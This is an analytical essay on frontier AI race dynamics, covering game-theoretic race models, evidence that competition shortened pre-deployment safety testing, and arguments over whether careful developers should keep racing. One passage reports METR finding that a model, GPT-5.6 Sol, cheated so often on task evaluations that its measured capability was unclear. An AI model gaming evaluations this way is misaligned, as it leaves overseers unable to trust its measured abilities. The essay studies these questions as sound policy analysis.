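It is unclear which of these cases applies to frontier AI. Companies publish test results for the models they sell but keep their newest models private, so each knows its own strength much better than its rivals'. More openness about capabilities should make the race safer if a lead of a few months has little effect on the outcome, but it may make the race more dangerous if such a lead decides everything and the leaders are nearly level. This is not an argument against letting outsiders check a company's precautions, because these models of the race are about knowledge of capabilities.

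*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind will use a risky technology before catching up only if it is both capable and very hostile to the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a short, simplified race in which players' unsafe choices were linked to what their opponent did, whether they were behind, and how the first round had gone. This supports the idea that people gamble when they fall behind, although the researchers had not planned these analyses. Because an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk, the experiment does not show whether people would also gamble if doing so endangered everybody.

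### Rushing into an expected loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner gains from the race on average. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a stranger case, in which a player deploys AGI even though it expects to end up worse off by doing so. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning applies to two companies.

The prize for a safe AGI is worth V. The first firm to deploy pays an entry cost I. With probability π its system is safe. The leader then gets a share 1 − S of the prize and the follower gets S. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster, and each firm loses D. Tan lets π rise with the time τ that the firm has spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. The leader's expected payoff L and the follower's expected payoff F are:

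L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a firm that stays out suffers as much as the firm that caused the disaster. When a firm compares going first with going second, this term cancels:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A firm therefore prefers to go first whenever the prize V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the disaster, D. But going first has a positive expected value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

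Suppose that I = 1, S = 0.2, π = 0.8 and D = 20. Each firm wants to go first once the prize is worth more than about 2.1, although going first has a positive expected value only above about 7.8. At a prize of 4, the leader expects −2.44 and the follower expects −3.36. Each firm would rather lead than follow, so both rush even though both expect a loss. Doubling D to 40 lowers these values to −6.44 and −7.36, but the advantage of going first is still 0.92, and the suicide region now extends to a prize of about 14.

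If one owner controlled both firms, it would count both losses and wait to deploy until the prize was worth 11.25. So a firm that deploys as soon as its own expected profit is positive still deploys earlier than is best for the two firms together.

Kapelko restates the model and finds that a suicide region exists whenever D exceeds IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is about 1.67 in this example. This condition follows from the two thresholds, unlike the one printed in Tan's paper, which contains V.

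### What if the rival might hold back?

The disaster cancels out of the firm's comparison only because the firm assumes somebody will deploy. If neither firm deploys, there is no prize and no disaster, so both get 0, which is better than −2.44 or −3.36. A firm would therefore hold back if it were certain its rival would too.

This makes the situation different from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the prisoner's dilemma a central belief of those who favour racing. It disputes that belief, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race and partly because winning may be worth less than people think. Inside the suicide region, Tan's payoffs make this a coordination game. Each firm does best to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes, so whether they race depends on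 how far they trust each other.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a probability q that its rival will never deploy if the firm itself holds back. With a prize of 4 and D at 20, waiting is worth −3.36(1 − q) and going first is worth −2.44, so the firm should wait if q is above about 27%. With D at 40, it should wait if q is above 12.5%. A larger disaster therefore restrains the firm, as long as it believes there is some chance that the rival will hold back. A larger prize has the opposite effect. With a prize of 7 and D at 20, the firm should wait only if q is above about 82%.

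Tan discusses a similar result from a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their study describes the situation before a race begins, while his own describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Some governments may think this way, but Tan assumes this pessimism from the start. A firm that is certain its rival won't hold back will rush, but in this example even modest trust is enough to stop it from rushing.

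Tan also concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because firms would only raise their estimate of D, which cancels out. Yet OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after the break-ins of summer 2026, possibly because the break-ins hurt the companies responsible much more than their rivals, so the loss did not cancel out.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing, in a model based on Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two states each choose to race or to be safe, and each has a threshold at which its fear of catastrophe outweighs its fear of the rival. Both choose safety if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. Between these cases, a leader confident of winning may pause while a state that is behind keeps racing.

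### Whether more companies make the race worse

In the public version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams always increases the danger, because the best two are more likely to be closely matched. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

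Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms still race. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This is close to Tan's argument, and it also assumes that the other firms will keep racing.

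More money or computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, it also makes a disaster less likely, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on capability, but above that number it makes a disaster more likely. A government that restricted computing power in an industry with only a few developers could therefore increase the danger.

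The model could also explain why some executives warn of extinction while spending billions on AI. They may sincerely prefer a slower race but see no point in slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support regulation for the same reason, since a rule that binds everybody relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. Support for regulation does not prove that an executive is sincere, however, because a leading firm might also want rules that keep others from catching up.

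Models differ on whether more rivals increase the danger. In the earlier paper by Polborn, one of the three economists, competition is typically most reckless with two players, and additional players make it safer. His players all finish a product and then compete with it, rather than racing to finish first, and the least careful player determines whether there is a disaster. With many competitors, a player that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins, so it has less reason to take the risk. This holds when players value winning less than they fear the disaster. If they value winning more, Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that a third competitor increases the danger.

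Armstrong and colleagues find a similar exception when teams know only their own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, their formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

In Polborn's model, a player that is more careful than its most reckless rival does not make the world any safer, because the rival already sets the level of danger. It only reduces its own chance of winning. In equilibrium, all players therefore loosen their restrictions to the same level, which the player that most wants to win determines. If a small advantage is decisive enough, everybody ends up with minimal restrictions, even if they all care far more about survival than about the prize.

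The case against splitting development among many firms is strongest when they are racing to finish first and share a fixed pool of chips and researchers. That describes frontier AI fairly well in the short run, but new companies also bring new investment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that more laboratories make each one race harder, and attributes most of the excess speed in its main example to the contest for the prize.

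### Prizes, products and repeated dealings

How well this applies to real companies depends on what the winner gets. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins and that the others' systems no longer matter. Contributors to the law and national security website Lawfare object that AI has no finish line, that competitors quickly copy new ideas, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first company in a market. If they are right, the follower's share S is high. Raising S from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the prize at which firms rush from 2.1 to 6.25, so in the example with a prize of 4, neither firm would want to go first. At S = 0.5, no firm ever gains by going first. But if AI can soon do most AI research, a small lead might grow into a large one, which would make the assumption of a single winner more realistic.

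Firms may even wait too long if they can learn from one another. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay its system to learn from its rivals' experiments. In their model, premature deployment is still possible when being first brings a strong advantage, and it becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

The models also assume that safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states as fact that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. That is surely true of the last months of testing, but less so of the safety work that, as Brundage pointed out, also makes a system useful. Suppose each unit of safety reduces a team's score by only half a unit. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1 can then choose 60% safety instead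 of 30% without falling behind. Safety methods that slow teams down less would therefore help even if the companies remained just as hostile to one another.

Developers also do not suffer equally from every disaster. If an accident is survivable, the company that caused it loses customers and may have to pay damages, while its rivals might even benefit. In Tan's example, an extra loss of 5 that falls only on the leader raises the prize at which firms rush from 2.1 to about 4.2, just enough to prevent a rush for a prize of 4. This protection disappears completely only in the case of extinction. Firms may also disagree about whose system is safer, and a firm that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has another reason to go first.

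Finally, both main models end with a single decision, whereas real developers release one AI system after another, watch what the others do, and can respond the next time. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that repeatedly choose their speed under a shared danger. According to Gan's summary, they found that low risk sustains perpetual racing but high risk rules it out, and that hidden capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain.

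## Has competition in fact shortened safety work?

Game theory suggests that closely matched developers will give up some safety to stay ahead. People who ask whether this has happened often confuse three claims: that developers compete, that competition makes them release models sooner, and that they do less safety work as a result. These claims are distinct because a company can release a model sooner by dropping features without cutting tests, and it can shorten its tests by automating them. There is strong evidence that developers compete, and good evidence that competition brought forward at least one important release. The evidence that it has reduced safety work is patchier.

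Few dispute that Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the AI testing company Arena, calls the rivalry "all-out war" in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, because OpenAI had done well with them. After Anthropic's coding tool took off in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own.

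### A chatbot in two weeks

The launch of ChatGPT is the clearest case of competition speeding up a release. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022, and later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. OpenAI was also working on assistants, and at one point considered launching one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November. Anthropic launched Claude a few months later and spent about three years catching up, according to Daily Sabah.

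This account comes from four unnamed people who spoke more than three years later. That is enough to make the order of events fairly reliable, but the account is less reliable about motives, which people remember less well than dates.

If the account is right, a rumour about a competitor led OpenAI to release ChatGPT three or four months earlier than it otherwise would have. Anthropic gained time for its own research by holding its model back, but this stopped delaying other companies' chatbots once OpenAI heard about the model. Holding a model back can therefore set off the same rush as releasing it, if rivals find out and expect a launch soon.

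The restraint may still have worked for most of 2022. If Anthropic had launched Claude that spring, OpenAI would presumably have hurried then and the chatbot boom would have started earlier, though nobody can check this.

The four sources describe a rushed product, but they do not identify any safety test that OpenAI skipped. OpenAI seems to have kept to its timetable for GPT-4, its strongest model. It began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, the month it had once considered for launching the assistant. The case is good evidence that competition speeds up releases, but it only weakly supports the claim that competition cuts safety work.

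### From months to days

More direct evidence came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper this, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, a much more capable model. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

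Testers can train a model further on specialised data, for instance about dangerous viruses, to find out how much a criminal could do with it. The report also said that OpenAI had promised to run such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. This is stronger evidence of reduced safety work than the shorter timetable, because automation could explain why testing took less time, but not why OpenAI didn't run these tests on its newer models.

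OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This reply has some merit, because a company that releases small improvements every few months can rerun the same automated tests each time. But a more capable model is likely to need some tests that nobody has designed yet, and automation helps least with those.

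Developers publish some of the dates in system cards, the documents in which they describe a new model and its tests. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the results, so individual figures may be wrong. They include these:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
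|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
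| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before OpenAI launched it in May 2024, so the big drop came in 2024. Testing times have since varied without a clear trend, and METR had two or three weeks with o3, which is longer than "days" suggests. The list leaves out every model whose developer did not disclose a time, and it mixes testers who do different jobs.

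All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives as an appropriate minimum for most tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that with three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. However, longer access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

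Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken a significant amount of time.

Anthropic tested the same model extensively itself. In its *System Card* (2026), the company calls the safety evaluation its most comprehensive yet and reports testing several versions during training. But the card also has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", and Anthropic acknowledges that it was getting harder to rule out dangerous capabilities with confidence. If a model scored below certain thresholds, Anthropic could easily conclude that it was unable to replace a junior researcher, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds. The company then relied mainly on impressions of how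 the model handled long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could replace a junior researcher. A developer in this position needs more time to test each model than it used to, so more work will be left undone even if the testing period stays the same length.

By July 2026 some outside testers were again saying they had days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Competition was only part of the problem. Several testers often had to share one limited connection to a model. Harder tests also use more computing power, and one company that wanted to build a realistic hacking test found that it would have to buy secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed many of the problems to the voluntary nature of access, which means testers have to stay on good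 terms with developers.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release. The company spent several weeks looking for weaknesses, then gave the model only to a small group of partners. When it announced this preview, OpenAI disclosed that the US government had requested the limited release, so some of the extra time was not the company's own initiative.

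More time would not have solved every problem with that model, either. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR had unusually deep access, including to the model's unedited reasoning and to reports of incidents inside OpenAI. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

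Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A company might refuse for security or political reasons, so the refusal alone is not evidence that Anthropic rushed the release.

Together, the figures make it likely that outside testers get much less time per model than they did in 2023. Competition is plausibly a cause, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the Financial Times' unnamed sources.

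### What insiders say

Staff are better placed than outsiders to know why a company shortened a test. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, calling its conduct irresponsible and saying that AI might wipe out humanity before 2030, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The resignation shows that at least one of Anthropic's own researchers was worried about its conduct. But the charge as reported is about how much risk a company may take in general, and one could accept it without believing that Anthropic had cut any particular test or safety budget.

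Even insiders may not know whether competition has shortened safety work. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Also, neither the people who leave in protest nor the executives who defend the company are a random sample of staff.

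### The race to sell shares

In 2026 the companies also began competing over their initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. OpenAI had told some investors that it was aiming for September. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Each wanted to list first, partly to influence how investors would value the other. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the obligations of a public company that soon. According to Daily Sabah, he told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could.

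This is evidence that the accountants worked faster because of competition. It bears on safety only if managers who promise investors fast growth are reluctant to delay a model. That is a reasonable assumption, but private investors want growth too.

On 12 September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given what safety and alignment would require (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The decision was probably less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and Friar had told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. Staying private also makes OpenAI's safety work harder to check. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, points out that OpenAI may be freer to spend on safety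 without public shareholders, but that customers will wait longer for disclosures about its finances and governance.

### What happened at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because investigators could read the company's internal documents. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing responded the next year by putting new engines on the 737, which was faster than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020 a US House committee concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to put schedule and cost ahead of safety.

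The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the company had a regulator, so neither the prospect of a ruinous accident nor regulation is always enough to keep a company careful. But Boeing's engineers already knew how to make the system safer, for example by comparing two sensors. AI developers often don't know how to correct a fault in a model's behaviour, so extra time might help them less than it would have helped Boeing. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX and wait for a repair, whereas nobody can recall a stolen model. No investigator has published internal records from an AI company that show managers trading a specific safety measure for speed.

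### When competition rewards care

Competition can also push companies towards safety. Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues in late 2020 to found a company that promised to put safety first. Many at OpenAI took this as a rebuke, and the new company became a major competitor. Brundage argued that customers may also prefer careful firms, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives building trust as one reason for inviting outside testers.

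These incentives are strongest for faults that customers notice, such as a coding agent that deletes files. Customers have little reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hit everyone, including people who bought from a competitor. Anthropic's commercial success owes a lot to a very good coding tool, so it is unclear how much its reputation for safety contributed.

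Finally, the belief that there is a race can produce one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. His criticism applies better to governments than to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rivalry is real. But even those two can believe a race is closer than it is. In November 2022 OpenAI rushed to release a chatbot before Anthropic, which did not release its own until the following year.

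## Should a careful developer keep racing so that a careless one does not win?

Some people who build frontier models believe that AI could end in catastrophe. They usually defend their work by arguing that somebody will build AGI whether or not their company takes part, and that whoever builds it first will have the most influence over what follows. On this view, a careful developer should stay in front, because slowing down would remove none of the danger and would let someone less careful take its place.

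Amodei has reasoned this way for years. In his September essay, he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reads another of Amodei's 2026 essays as saying flatly that others will build AI regardless.

The argument for racing can be strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, its rival's has a 10% chance, and only the first system finished matters. If a year of safety work halves the risk, as in the earlier example, a three-month delay lowers the careful developer's risk to 4.2%. But if the delay has more than about a 14% chance of letting the rival finish first, it raises the overall risk. With these numbers, a company that is level with a reckless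 rival would be right not to wait.

The case for racing weakens quickly if the rival is less reckless. If the rival's system has a 6% risk, the careful developer should wait unless the chance of being overtaken is above 44%. If the two are equally careful, waiting always lowers the risk.

### Whether somebody else would build it

People who say that AGI is coming anyway may mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody will build it at about the same time even if a careful developer slows down. Only the second claim, if true, would make slowing down pointless.

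Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He says new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and laws can change which directions are profitable. Frontier AI needs more money and computing power than most organisations can find. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

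*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries and predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. So the premise that others will build AGI if a careful developer stops is probably true in the long run. It is also true in the short run for any single American company, because its American competitors would take its place within months. It is much less likely to hold if all the leading companies slowed down.

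In the Associated Press report that WPXI carried, Amodei gives two reasons besides inevitability for not pausing: AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would still refuse to pause, his case rests on the benefits and his confidence in safety, and the risk that a worse rival wins is only an additional reason.

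### What it is worth to be first

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a nation with powerful AI to Second World War Marines, and a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen. Three years is several times the gap between today's leading developers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

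A company that is a few months ahead could become impossible to catch if its AI speeds up its research enough. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but METR's findings about Anthropic make the possibility harder to dismiss than it was a year ago. If it does not happen, a careful company that slows down will lose customers and income, but this will do little harm to the world.

### Every developer can be the careful one

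Under this argument, careful developers should race, but each developer decides for itself whether it is careful. OpenAI began with a promise to put safety ahead of winning. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Anthropic's founders left their previous employer because they didn't feel its leadership was taking these issues seriously. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, an engineer at the Chinese developer DeepSeek rejected calls to slow down because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. By his standard, DeepSeek may well be the responsible company.

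These people can all be sincere and still be wrong about who is safest. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each honestly estimate how dangerous their systems are, with some error. The developer with the lowest estimate will go ahead first, and it is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. A developer's confidence in its own precautions is therefore poor evidence that it should win.

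Karpf adds that Anthropic, the company asking everyone to slow down, is currently winning. If all developers slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. That gives it a commercial reason to like the proposal, though the proposal could still be right.

Rivals may also use a careful company's presence as an excuse. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but says that by building AI they make it "okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

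### Building a lead and spending it

A developer could go fast now to build a lead, then slow down just before the most dangerous step and do safety work while its rivals catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this for the United States in 2024, writing of the ability to "cash in" parts of a healthy lead. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He warned that the attempt might be futile.

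How much this improves safety depends on the size of the lead. In the table, the assumed risk starts at 10% and halves with each year of work.

| Time spent | What it corresponds to | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A plausible gap between American laboratories | 8.4% |
| 6 months | The low end of Amodei's range for the lead over China | 7.1% |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average for the lead over China | 6.7% |
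| 12 months | The high end of Amodei's range | 5.0% |
| 24 months | The whole lead in Amodei's 2025 example | 2.5% |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports this average from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the article estimates that the real lead is about two months longer.

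In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the table, that much time lowers the risk from 10% to between 5% and 2.5%. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would have to use up the entire lead to remove about a sixth of the risk.

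In practice, the careful developer would probably spend less time on safety. Rivals keep their newest models private, so a company that believes it is three months ahead may be only one month ahead. A lead also shrinks if rivals speed up. If AI doubles a rival's pace, a gap that would take six months to close at its present pace takes three.

Staying in front may also leave everyone with less time. Suppose a careful company has a three-month lead, but its participation makes its rivals hurry, so that AGI arrives three months sooner. If safety research lowers the risk as fast before AGI as after it, the lead only makes up for the lost time. If Daily Sabah's account is right, OpenAI brought ChatGPT's release forward by at least three months because of a rumour about Anthropic.

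The leader's caution also doesn't make the next company's system any safer. If the leader waits three months and releases at 8.4%, and a rival then releases a separate system at 10%, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 17.6%, compared with 19% without the wait. To reduce the risk much further, the leader must use its safe system to prevent a disaster from the rival's system, for example by sharing its safety methods with the rival or by helping a government to stop the rival. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to negotiate an international safety regime from its position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how this would work.

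A developer can at least choose to give up some of its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. But the claim comes from the company itself, and its researchers may have used the model in the meantime.

Without coordination, a company with a lead of today's size has time to run a round of tests, protect its weights better and fix known faults, but not to do one or two years of alignment research. A company that needs that much time must persuade its rivals to slow down too, or let them overtake it.

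### The race to the top

Anthropic also justifies staying near the front by arguing that good practice spreads from there. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety as well as capability. His best example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they accept the job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

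This needs no agreement between the companies and no new law. Mowshowitz likes it too, though he suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. Some evidence suggests that rivals do copy each other. After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators (independent assessors with access close to an employee's), OpenAI made the same promise. Mowshowitz finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

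In the 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei described a second way a good example can put pressure on competitors. If one company is visibly more responsible than the rest, regulators have more reason to act against the others. This works among Western companies because one law can bind them all. He did not think this approach could work between the United States and China, because no authority sits above both countries.

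Companies are most likely to copy practices that help them recruit staff or avoid regulation without slowing them down much, such as research on how models work internally. They are much less likely to copy a long delay, because they would lose months of progress, and racing discourages this practice most.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a race to the top on safety, and that it spurs its rivals on in both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate. He also points out that even Amodei accepts that a company can set an example when it is second or tied for first.

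That concession removes the reason to be ahead of everybody. A company still needs to be good enough that rivals notice when it takes their recruits, so it probably couldn't set an example from two years behind. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close runner-up makes the leader give up safety. A company that wanted to set an example without adding to that pressure would have to convince the leader that it would not overtake, even if it could.

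### The argument from China

American law can bind every American company but not Chinese ones, so China is the hardest case for anyone who wants to slow down. Amodei fears that powerful AI could let autocracies repress people more deeply, and perhaps permanently. If he is right, a few years of China leading in AI could do irreversible harm.

American officials often argue against slowing down. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

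Chinese companies have shown little interest in slowing down voluntarily. They released 16 models in a single month after Amodei's appeal, NDTV Profit reports. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. But the number of releases is a poor measure of how fast the best Chinese models are improving, and many of the gains may depend on American work.

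ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. The developers train on the outputs of American models (a method called distillation), buy training data after it has become cheaper, and adopt techniques that others have already shown to work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

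Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow the American laboratories. According to the article, this would shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough and based on scarce evidence, but they weaken Sacks's view, because a month of American delay need not shorten the lead by a full month.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they should make their lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks much of the anxiety comes from Chinese strengths that matter little for frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it cannot turn the extra power into computing without advanced chips. Unless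 somebody decides in advance how large a lead is enough, "get ahead first" will always be a reason to put off the safety work that the lead was supposed to make time for.

### What racing does to both countries

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would endanger America in three ways: America might lose, the race might provoke a war, and America and its rival might both lose control of the AI they build. Governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI, so each might misjudge its strength and go to war believing it would win. A government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before the advantage became permanent. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

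They also give reasons for doubt. Many officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Their argument about losing control is stronger because it doesn't depend on either country deciding to go to war. A race leaves less time for alignment, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

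They object that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on China to wait while America pulls ahead, and on the American government to use the lead for safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now.

A fear of Chinese dominance can still justify some extra risk, and the enmity measure from the earlier model can be used to calculate how much. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of being first from 70% to 90%, but also raises the risk of disaster from 5% to 15%, whoever wins. Racing is then worthwhile for America only if America considers a Chinese success at least half as bad as a disaster. If racing raises the risk only to 10%, the threshold falls to about a quarter.

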